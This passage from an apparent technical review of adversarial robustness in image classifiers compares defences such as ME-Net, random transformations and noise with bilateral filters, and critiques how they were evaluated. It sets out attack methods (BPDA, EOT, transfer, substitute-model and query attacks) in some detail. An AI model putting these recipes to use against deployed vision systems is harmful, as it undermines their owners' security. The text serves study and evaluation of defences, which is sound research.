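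Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise a different feature of the leaderboard, its single budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes an error. If d(xⱼ) is the size of the smallest change found for image xⱼ, the robust accuracy at any budget is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[d(x_j) > \varepsilon\big]$$

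Searching once per image for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel it gives robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose these changes are 0, 0.01, 0.025, 0.04 and 0.06 for five images, where 0 means that the network mislabels the unaltered image. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.031 and 20% at 0.05.

Scionis and colleagues built their set of attacks with a program that repeatedly gave more computing time to whichever attack improved the result most for the computation it used. They ran the program on 17 models and held back another 13 for testing. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the new set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, by 1.5 points on average. Under ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. On the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in the study, the two methods never differed by more than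 half a point at 8/255, which independently supports AutoAttack's scores on this kind of network.

The rankings are less reliable than the scores because they change with the perturbation budget and the norm. One network came third on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, scoring 66.5% while the two ahead of it scored 67.8%, but it came first when Scionis and colleagues compared the whole ℓ∞ curves. It ranked in the bottom half of the 20 networks under each of the other three norms they tested. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Some of this movement means little, because the networks were trained under several norms and all score close to zero at very large budgets.

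The group also propose saving computing time by first running only a short attack on a new defence. If the resulting curve is below an established defence's curve under a full attack, the tester can reject the new defence, because a longer attack can only lower its curve further. This is a sensible way to screen candidates, but it doesn't prove which defence is better, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound that a stronger attack might lower.

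The new method is currently a weaker test of input transformations than AutoAttack. All its attacks use gradients, so it has no equivalent of Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. They say testers could add black-box attacks to the set.

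## Has any later transformation improved on adversarial training?

Judging by the evidence so far, later transformations have probably not improved on adversarial training. Outside groups re-tested two of the main candidates, ME-Net and random combinations of image transformations, and both scored below adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10. A third candidate, a combination of noise and filtering from 2026, scores slightly above a comparable adversarially trained network, but its designers ran those tests themselves and several of their attacks were weak.

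### ME-Net: deleting pixels and filling the gaps

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes pixels at random, then rebuilds the picture from those that remain. The idea is that deletion breaks up the delicate pattern an attacker adds across many pixels, while the object is a large structure that can lose some pixels and still be recognisable.

It treats the image as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers. It puts the red, green and blue layers of a colour image side by side, so a CIFAR-10 image becomes a table of 32 rows and 96 columns. A random mask keeps each entry with probability p and sets the others to zero.

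The rebuilding step assumes that pictures have low rank. A matrix has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of one row, and rank r if it takes r such matrices, added together, to make it. The standard way of splitting a matrix into these parts gives each part a weight, called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the weights. If X is the masked picture, the program looks for the matrix M with the smallest nuclear norm that roughly agrees with the surviving pixels:

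$$\min_{M} \|M\|_* \quad \text{such that } M_{ij} \approx X_{ij} \text{ for every surviving pixel } (i,j)$$

Suppose a 2×2 image has values of 0.8 and 0.4 in its top row, and 0.6 and a deleted pixel in its bottom row. Filling in the deleted pixel with 0 gives a nuclear norm of 1.28. Filling it in with 0.3 gives 1.12, the smallest possible value, because the bottom row is then three quarters of the top row and the matrix has rank 1.

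Real images fit this assumption only approximately. Yang and colleagues counted how many singular values it takes to capture 90% of an image's energy (the sum of the squared singular values). The vast majority of images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN needed fewer than five, out of a possible 28 or 32.

The group trained networks in two ways. The simpler method makes ten masked and rebuilt copies of every training image, each with a different p, and trains the network on them in the ordinary way. The other adds adversarial training. Because the rebuilding step has no usable gradient, the training attack is PGD with BPDA, which treats the transformation's slope as 1. With either method, the defence draws one random mask for each test image, rebuilds the image and classifies the result.

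### What the designers measured

Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of PGD against the plain adversarially trained networks and 1,000 steps of BPDA against ME-Net. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the SVHN figures aren't comparable with the 2018 ones, which used 12/255.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust | ME-Net with adversarial training: clean | ME-Net with adversarial training: robust | Pixels kept |
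|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.5% | 91.6% | 97.4% | 91.0% | 20–40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 45.0% | 84.0% | 52.8% | 40–60% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 87.3% | 46.8% | 88.7% | 55.1% | 40–60% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 47.1% | 87.6% | 69.4% | 20–40% |

Adding ME-Net to adversarial training brought no improvement on MNIST. It raised robust accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on SVHN, and slightly raised clean accuracy on both. Yang and colleagues attribute the large gain on SVHN to the especially low rank of its images. Taking a majority vote over ten masks added another 1 to 2 points on each dataset. Without adversarial training, ME-Net still scored 40.8% on CIFAR-10, where earlier transformations had fallen to 9% or less.

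These results depend heavily on the share of pixels kept. On SVHN, an adversarially trained ME-Net that kept 80–100% of the pixels had a clean accuracy of 93.5% but a robust accuracy of only 34.3%, well below plain adversarial training. Keeping 20–40% gave the 87.6% clean accuracy and 69.4% robust accuracy in the table. Yang and colleagues list the 93.5% in a separate comparison of clean accuracy, so their best clean and best robust figures come from different networks.

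Some of ME-Net's gain may come from the extra training images. With one mask per training image, it scored 47.4% under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, barely above the plain network's 45.0%. It scored 49.3% with five masks and 52.8% with ten.

Yang and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, using the trained model that Athalye and colleagues had released. Its accuracy fell to 59.4% after seven steps of BPDA, 18.4% after 100 and 12.3% after 1,000. These results help establish how much of the collapse came from the longer search, which the 2018 re-test had left open. The designers' own attack had also used seven steps and left accuracy at about 80%, so on these figures the better gradient took away about 20 points and the longer search another 47.

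There were already signs that ME-Net's lead was smaller than it looked. With 100 attack steps and a single run, it led the plain ResNet-18 by 53.5% to 45.1%. With 50 restarts, the lead shrank to 3.1 points (44.8% to 41.7%). Part of the drop in ME-Net's score is due to chance, since ME-Net keeps drawing new masks and an image counts as broken if any one of the 50 runs produces a wrong label.

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One computes the adversarial change on a rebuilt version of the picture. The other restricts the change to the main low-rank structure of the original picture, on the theory that ME-Net preserves this structure. The adversarially trained network kept 62.5% accuracy under the first attack and 74.7% under the second, which they present as evidence of robustness. But plain BPDA had already reduced its accuracy to 52.8%, so testers learn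 nothing new about the defence from these weaker attacks.

### The re-test with averaged gradients

Tramèr and colleagues chose ME-Net as one of their thirteen cases because it closely resembled defences that others had already broken, but its evaluation looked thorough. They found that the attacks in that evaluation had not properly handled ME-Net's random masks.

At each step, the original attack computed its gradient for a single mask. Because the mask removes half the pixels, that gradient shows how to fool the network using only the remaining half, and the next step uses a different half. The steps therefore partly undo each other. Restarts don't help, because the gradients are just as noisy in every new run. EOT fixes this by averaging the gradient over many masks before each step. The black-box attacks in the original evaluation couldn't replace EOT, since the two that query the network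 also do badly against random defences.

Tramèr and colleagues worked with the designers' own code and models. They first repeated the original attack to check that they got similar results, then averaged the gradient over 40 masks at every step:

| ME-Net on CIFAR-10, fast version | BPDA, one mask per step | BPDA, 40 masks per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

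The same ResNet-18 scores over 40% with adversarial training and no transformation, so adding ME-Net made adversarial training worse, as thermometer encoding had. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the same cause, that the attack used during training was too weak.

The "fast version" replaces nuclear-norm minimisation with a cheaper method that drops the small singular values of the masked image. The adversarially trained nuclear-norm network has not been re-tested with the new attack, because training one takes about ten years of processor time and Tramèr and colleagues could not get a trained copy. I don't expect it to hold up much better than the fast version. The two scored within a point of each other in the original tests (52.8% for nuclear-norm and 51.9% for fast), and without adversarial training the nuclear-norm version fell to 13% under the new attack. The re-test also covered only CIFAR-10.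 The 22-point gain on SVHN remains unconfirmed because it was measured with the original attack, which did no averaging.

Tramèr and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the output of the defence's fast version was roughly identical to the masked picture. The rebuilding step, which was supposed to restore the low-rank structure, was doing almost nothing. They then removed the transformation and attacked the network alone, which had been trained only on masked pictures and not on adversarial ones. They could not push its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero. Training on damaged pictures does seem to make a network a little more robust, which supports part of the designers' intuition, though not the part about low rank.

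The same study includes a second transformation added to an adversarially trained network, called Mixup Inference. It blends each incoming image with other, randomly chosen images, at 60% to 40%, and averages the network's outputs over several blends. The original evaluation reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, against 42.5% for the same network without the blending. That attack computed a separate adversarial image for each of several blends and then averaged the images, each of which had failed on its own. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole blending process, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, about the same as without the blending.

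### Many random transformations at once

A designer might respond to attackers who average over random masks by adding so much randomness that averaging stops working. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) applied a random selection from many individually weak transformations to each image, in random order and with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, noise and colour changes among these transformations, and notes that the original tests used only ImageNet.

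Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of previous work, which means the previous accuracy in that comparison was about 4% or less. They used BPDA and EOT, so they avoided the evaluation mistakes of 2018. The weak point in their evaluation turned out to be the differentiable approximation they used on the backward pass.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defence, since its designers could explain it but could not release the code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255 with 40 steps of PGD and EOT. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, and the attack took its gradients from these imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues compared that with two alternatives:

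| Gradient used in the attack | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| From the trained imitations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Slope treated as 1 throughout | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where it exists, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The trained imitations did worse than the crude assumption that every transformation has a slope of 1. One reason is that each output pixel in the imitation networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a random crop of a 224-pixel-wide picture can move its contents much further. The attack also passes a picture through several transformations in a row, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole gradient. BPDA works only as well as the approximation the tester picks, and most of the transformations here did not need one.

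Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind they could. They took 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automatic search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each. The defence classifies several transformed copies of an image and averages the resulting probabilities.

Against it they designed a new attack, aimed at the noise in the gradient. Let σ measure how much the gradient varies from one draw to another. For a smooth, convex problem, the error left after T steps is of the order

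$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Once the second term dominates, doubling σ quadruples the number of steps needed to get equally close. Neural networks aren't convex, so this is only a guide, but it explains why an attack with very noisy gradients can appear to have converged when it has made little progress.

They reduced the noise partly by changing the loss. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack first averages the network's raw class scores over n draws and then compares the average score of the true class y with that of its strongest rival:

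$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x)) \qquad\qquad L = \max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y$$

The attack also gives extra weight to the gradient through the network's shortcut connections, and it carries momentum from earlier steps so that one misleading draw can't reverse its direction. All three changes strengthened the attack. On Imagenette, where ordinary EOT left accuracy at 70.79%, momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, the other two changes together to 51%, and the full attack to 6.34%.

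| Attack on the tuned defence, no adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD with ordinary EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

AutoAttack did worst of the three, even with gradients averaged over ten draws. One reason is that it usually stops attacking an image as soon as the network mislabels it. That makes sense against a fixed network, but a random defence may mislabel an image on one draw and label it correctly on the next nine.

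With the stronger attack, the group could run the comparison that matters here, between adversarial training with and without random transformations. They trained the defence against 50 steps of the new attack, five times the usual number:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Imagenette clean | Imagenette robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 81.90% | 45.30% | 78.25% | 37.10% |
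| TRADES | 81.26% | 46.89% | 87.43% | 33.19% |
| Random transformations | 81.12% | 29.91% | 89.04% | 6.34% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.69% | 41.30% | 88.83% | 8.68% |

On CIFAR-10, the combination's robust accuracy was 4 points lower than that of plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower too. On Imagenette it was hardly robust. Sitawarin and colleagues again blame the training attack. Their attack needs more than a thousand steps before its success levels off, which is too much computation to repeat for every training image. A fast, strong attack on random defences might still make the combination work, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain on CIFAR-10.

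### Why randomness and accuracy conflict

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that the problem with random transformations goes beyond weak attacks. Randomness hinders an attacker only if the network reacts differently to different draws, so that a change that works under one draw fails under another. But such a network will also mislabel some ordinary pictures when the draw is unlucky. Designers prevent this by training on transformed pictures until the network gives the same answer whatever the draw. The randomness protects the network less as this training succeeds, because a change that fools it under one draw will then tend to fool it under the others as well.

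ME-Net seems to have lost some accuracy to its masking and still been open to attack. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it sometimes mislabelled a picture just because of a bad mask, and 40 masks were enough to find a change to the picture that fooled it under most of them.

Even if the argument is right, a transformation could help without confusing the attacker. It might shrink the attacker's change to the image before it reaches the network, or training on the damaged images might teach the network something useful. The bare ME-Net classifier is a small example of the second.

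Diffusion purification adds noise to the input image and then uses a diffusion model to remove that noise in stages, to try to remove the attacker's change along with it. An attacker faces fresh noise on every run and must backpropagate through a long chain of stages, which are two of the three gradient problems described in 2018. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the early results because testers had mostly used attacks tuned for adversarially trained networks. Using PGD with averaged gradients and a shorter chain of stages for the backward pass, they measured considerably lower robust accuracy than the original tests had.

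### Gaussian noise followed by bilateral filters

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues propose a much simpler transformation in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026). Their method adds random noise to every colour value, then smooths the image many times with a filter that preserves edges. Both steps run during training and when the network classifies an image.

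The noise has a variance of 0.032, or a typical size of 0.18 on the 0 to 1 scale, nearly six times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The bilateral filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of its neighbours q:

$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} I(q)\; G_s\big(\|p-q\|\big)\; G_r\big(|I(p)-I(q)|\big)$$

G_s gives less weight to pixels further away, and G_r gives less weight to pixels of a different brightness or colour. W_p scales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the first filter, a neighbour that differs by 0.1 gets 61% of the weight of an identical one, and a neighbour that differs by 0.5 gets about four millionths of it. The filter therefore averages away small differences, including most adversarial ones, but preserves sharp edges such as the boundary between a dark cat and a pale sofa.

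The designers' theory is about the shape of the regions in which adversarial images lie. An idealised filter leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every departure from them. If it halves every change, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can in effect move the network's input by only about 0.016. Such a filter fails when a thin filament of adversarial images comes close to the original image. Noise works well against filaments, because a random change will usually move the image out of one, but it fails when adversarial images fill a large ball, because the changed image is still inside. For a fixed total volume of adversarial images, it's hard for the region both to contain a large ball and to come close to the original, so each defence should work where the other fails.

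I find this a useful picture but a weak argument about real attacks. Stalder and colleagues assume that clean images pass through the filter unchanged, and they acknowledge that every real filter violates this assumption. They derived the bounds mostly for straight-line (ℓ2) distance, while the main tests use ℓ∞. They also describe their conclusions about the shape of the regions as qualitative and untested.

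They first tried the two parts separately on a small CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial training:

| Transformation | Clean | APGD, 8/255 | PGD with EOT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filters, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then five times as many filters at test time | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
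| Fast adversarial training, no transformation | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The combination gained more than the sum of the two parts' separate gains, which is the "supralinear" effect in the title. The same effect appeared under four of the six attacks and measurements the designers compared. It did not appear on ImageNet10, another small subset of ImageNet, where noise alone did about as well as noise with filters. The designers suspect that each part already works so well there that little is left to gain.

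In the right-hand column, averaging over the noise roughly halved the scores of all three noise-based versions without extra filters, and even the best version scored almost 10 points below a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. So the transformation isn't a replacement for adversarial training, and Stalder and colleagues went on to combine the two.

### Does it add to adversarial training?

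The combined networks are wide ResNets trained with TRADES and diffusion-generated images. In the names below, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the two networks marked "published", and Stalder and colleagues trained the rest.

| CIFAR-10 network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-4 | 1 million | 87.44% | 58.28% | not needed |
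| 28-4 with noise and filters | 1 million | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| 28-10 | 1 million | 88.96% | 61.60% | not needed |
| 28-10 with noise and filters | 1 million | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| 28-10, longer training | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% | not needed |
| 28-10, longer training, with noise and filters | 20 million | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| 82-12, published | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% | not needed |
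| 82-12 with noise and filters | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| 94-16, published (the record) | 300 or 500 million; sources differ | 93.68% | 73.71% | not needed |

Stalder and colleagues compare their defence's score of 74.32% with the record of 73.71% and claim a lead of 0.6 points. But the defence makes random choices, so the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise is the fairer test, and on that test the defence trails the record by 0.7 points. Neither gap means much, because with 10,000 test images chance alone can easily move a score near 73% by 0.4 points, and the group had the computing time for only one run of each large network. Their abstract ranks the defence second on RobustBench under AutoAttack and third overall, although RobustBench's rules exclude such defences.

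A better comparison uses the same architecture. At 82-12, the transformation is 1.6 points ahead of the published network (73.00% against 71.41%) with a third of the generated images, but 2.9 points behind in clean accuracy. The designers attribute most of that loss to using fewer images and to slight differences in training, which is plausible, since the smaller networks lost little or no clean accuracy.

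For those smaller networks, Stalder and colleagues trained the versions with and without the transformation themselves, on the same images and for the same number of epochs. The gains under the averaged attack are 4.1, 5.6 and 6.5 points. If they are real, they are the best result for any transformation in this field. They may be somewhat too high, because the group's plain networks scored a little below the published versions of the same designs and the group could not work out why. With a hundred filters, the transformation adds less than 0.1% to the computation of the 82-12 network.

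Stalder and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the largest network gained less. Robust accuracy may be approaching a ceiling, or large networks may learn something like the filter by themselves, in which case the transformation mostly saves training time.

### How hard did the designers attack it?

The attack built for this defence, which Stalder and colleagues call TABPDA, leaves out the noise and computes adversarial images on a picture that has passed only through the filters. They argue that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered picture is the true average output of the transformation. That would be right for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, including the noise, so filtering the average picture is not the same as averaging the filtered pictures.

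The attack also looks weak in practice. In the ImageNet10 tests, it did less damage than PGD with EOT to every version of the network, and it reduced the undefended network's accuracy only to 16.1%, compared with 10.9% under standard APGD. ME-Net's purpose-built attacks had the same defect. APGD and TABPDA also ran for only 10 steps, and PGD with EOT ran for only 50 steps with two draws per step, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used 40 draws against ME-Net.

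The designers themselves raise the possibility of gradient masking. Their defence did surprisingly well at budgets larger than the one used in training, and under ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. The unusual advantage at large budgets disappeared under TABPDA, an attack they designed to get round masking. They conclude that the filter probably masks gradients to some extent, but that the remaining gain reflects real robustness. That gain was at least 5.5 points at the standard budget in each of the attacks they ran on the smaller wide ResNets.

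The first conclusion seems right. The second depends on TABPDA being a strong attack, and the small-network results give another reason for doubt. Going from 10 filters to 50 at test time raised accuracy under PGD with EOT from 18.9% to 30.8%, although the networks had trained with only 10. More smoothing may really help, but the gradient may also just degrade as it passes back through 50 filters in a row, much as it did in PixelDefend's long chain of steps.

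AutoAttack with EOT isn't conclusive either. It left Sitawarin and colleagues' random defence with 61.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a better attack reduced accuracy to 29.91%. That defence was far more random than a layer of Gaussian noise, so I wouldn't expect such a large drop here, but a drop of two points would erase the lead over the published 82-12 network.

The defence could also improve with a different training attack. Its designers used ordinary PGD, which they say gradient masking hinders, and they suggest something like TABPDA instead. They did not test the defence on MNIST or SVHN.

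## What do black-box tests add to white-box tests?

Black-box tests can find adversarial images that a white-box attack missed, and they measure how a defence holds up against attackers who can't see its weights. The two kinds of test can give very different results. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 88.6% accuracy against adversarial images transferred from public models, but 0% against white-box PGD. Such a network is useful only if its owner can keep the weights secret and stop attackers from building a good imitation.

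### How a transfer attack runs

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a source network and submits the altered images to the target. This works because networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. A more thorough attack on the source doesn't always transfer better, because it can exploit quirks that the target doesn't share. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that one-step FGSM images transferred best of all the attacks they tried. Newer transfer attacks use momentum or randomly alter the image during the search, so that the final image depends less on the source network.

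The source model can be a public one that the attacker downloads or a copy that the attacker retrains. To retrain a copy, the attacker needs similar training images and some idea of how the target's owner trained the target. Testers often let the attacker use the target's own training set, which favours the attacker.

Otherwise, the attacker can train a substitute on the target's answers. *Beware the Black-Box* uses a method from Papernot and colleagues (2017) for this. The attacker sends some images to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains the substitute on them. The attacker then makes a new image from each old one:

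$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

O(x) is the label the target gave, s is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in these tests. Each step moves an image in the direction that changes the substitute's score fastest, so the target's label for the new image gives the attacker a lot of information about where the two networks differ. The attacker gets labels for the new images, adds them to the old ones and retrains the substitute. The set doubles each round, so an attacker who starts with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 400,000 labelled images in the fourth round.

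### The source changes the score

Tramèr and colleagues trained one MNIST network on FGSM images, then attacked it using several source models that had standard training, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The accuracies below are 100% minus their published error rates.

| Network used to compute the FGSM images | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 96.3% |
| The target itself, after a small random step | 82.9% |
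| Same architecture as the target | 88.1% |
| A different two-layer convolutional network | 90.2% |
| A three-layer convolutional network | 78.5% |
| The same three-layer network, trained with random pixels missing | 70.7% |
| A network with no convolutional layers | 78.1% |

A tester who had tried only the different two-layer network would have reported 90.2%, almost 20 points too high. Copying the target's architecture didn't give the strongest attack either. The white-box FGSM attack reduced accuracy the least, which is a sign of gradient masking.

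A transfer test from an undefended source can miss this sign. *Between-Class Adversarial Training for Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification* (2023) uses such a test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN to show that its networks don't rely on obfuscated gradients. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training would have passed the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, because only adversarial images from an adversarially trained source lowered its accuracy more than the white-box attack did. A transfer test for gradient masking therefore needs at least one adversarially trained source.

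### Attacks that only ask questions

A query attack needs no source network. In a score-based attack, the target returns its confidence in each class, and the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time. If eᵢ is a change to value i alone and h is a small number, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. Square Attack avoids this cost because it doesn't estimate the gradient.

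In a decision-based attack, the target returns only a label. To attack an image of a frog, the attacker starts from a picture that the target labels a truck and tests the point halfway between the two. If the target labels that point a truck, the attacker next tests a point halfway from there to the frog, and otherwise tests one closer to the truck. Ten queries locate a boundary on this line to within a thousandth of its length. The attacker then queries random points nearby to estimate the boundary's direction, moves along it towards the frog, and repeats the search.

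Randomness in the defence disrupts both methods. Suppose the score differs by 0.0005 between nudging a pixel up and nudging it down, while the defence's noise typically moves each score by 0.05. The attacker then has to average about 20,000 pairs of queries per pixel to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. In the decision-based search, a single label changed by the noise can make the attacker search the wrong half of the line.

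Sitawarin and colleagues tested random input noise as a defence against Square Attack on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 queries, the attack cut an undefended network's accuracy to 0.2%. When they added noise with a typical size of 0.01 to each input, the same network kept 53.2% accuracy, and with noise of 0.02 it kept 66.2%. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.3% to 92.0% and 89.2%, respectively.

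The weights hadn't changed, so most of this gain probably comes from disrupting the search rather than removing adversarial images. That may still help against an attacker limited to 1,000 queries. But a tester who sees a query attack fail against a random defence learns little about the defence's white-box robustness. For this reason, *Beware the Black-Box* leaves out attacks that rely only on queries.

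### Training on other networks' adversarial images

Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples transferred from other models. Tramèr and colleagues designed it to fix a fault in single-step adversarial training, where a network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface around each training image so that the one-step attack moves in a poor direction.

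They found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet. A one-step attack left it with 73.4% accuracy. Taking a random step of half the budget before the gradient step reduced accuracy to 35.2%. Two ordinary gradient steps left 41.7%, so the gradient at the original picture was less useful to the attack than a random direction.

Their remedy is to compute some of the adversarial training images on other networks with fixed weights, because the network in training can't weaken attacks that don't depend on its own weights. For each batch, the program randomly picks either the network in training or one of the fixed networks, and replaces half the images with one-step adversarial images computed on the network it picked.

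The table gives ImageNet accuracy at a budget of 16/256. The transfer column shows the lowest accuracy under any of 20 attacks. These attacks were made using three networks not used in training and a combination of all three.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
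| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training raised the worst transfer score by about 7 points on both architectures. On MNIST, it raised one network's worst transfer score from 89.2% to 93.5%. Adding a third fixed network barely improved the transfer score and lowered the white-box score by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the network during training, and much less from varying the sources.

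The white-box column makes the method look more robust than it is, because it uses only the one-step attack. The ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the ordinary adversarially trained one against iterative attacks and against the one-step attack preceded by a random step. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge this and claim robustness only against black-box attackers. They also prove a bound on the error under future black-box attacks, but it holds only if those attacks are, on average, not much stronger than the ones in training, which nobody can check in advance.

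A 2017 competition tested that claim. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round, scoring 95.3% against other teams' attacks. Its designers then published the weights, which removed the claim's main condition by letting anyone attack the model directly. Most of the top entries in the final round built on it, including Xie and colleagues' random resizing.

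Average scores hid large differences between the finalists. The winner averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another team randomly changed each image before it reached the published network, and scored at least 53.6% under every attack submitted, including white-box attacks on that network. The attackers targeted the network without the random changes, though, so this wasn't a white-box test of the whole defence.

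### Nine defences and attackers with more data

*Beware the Black-Box* measures how much protection nine defences add when the attacker builds a substitute model. It uses CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes. Most of the defences use the same base network, and none includes adversarial training, because the study measures each defence's separate contribution.

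The weakest attacker trains a source model on the original data and labels and never queries the defence. The other attackers train substitute models on the defence's outputs, starting with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its training images. When attackers started with all the training images, seven of the nine defences on each dataset gained less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The exceptions were BUZz and The Odds are Odd on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and the Barrage of Random Transforms on Fashion-MNIST.

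BUZz runs several networks, each behind its own secret, fixed transformation, and rejects an image as adversarial unless they all assign it the same class. The Odds are Odd adds noise to many copies of an image and rejects it if the class scores shift suspiciously. The table gives the share of iterative attacks with momentum that failed on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's share of the training images | Undefended | Barrage, four transformations | The Odds are Odd | BUZz, eight networks |
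|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 73.3% | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 52.5% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 61.1% | 94.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 45.7% | 58.8% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 44.3% | 57.8% | 92.6% |
| Clean accuracy | 92.8% | 75.1% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

More data made the attack stronger against every network here, but measuring a defence by its gain over an undefended network can hide this. The Barrage's score fell by 29 points, yet its gain rose from −6 points to +18 because the undefended network's score fell even more.

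These scores count a rejected image as a failed attack, so they aren't robust accuracies in the usual sense. BUZz stopped 92.6% of attacks but correctly labelled only 75.7% of clean images, 17 points fewer than the undefended network. The Odds are Odd lowered clean accuracy by 21 points. A two-network version of BUZz had a better trade-off, gaining 49 points against attacks and losing 8 in clean accuracy.

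On Fashion-MNIST, the undefended network scored 11.1%. BUZz with eight networks scored 92.0% but lost 16 points of clean accuracy, and the Barrage with six transformations scored 41.7% but lost 15. The Odds are Odd gained only 2 points and lost 18 points of clean accuracy, so its success on CIFAR-10 did not extend to Fashion-MNIST.

BUZz's lead is also partly due to how the attack works. The attacker discards every image that the defence rejects, so a defence that rejects many images leaves less data for training the substitute model. On CIFAR-10, BUZz did slightly better against the attacker with queries (92.6%) than against the one without (89.2%). An attacker who used the rejections, or who worked out the secret transformations, might do much better than either.

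### A defence against public models only

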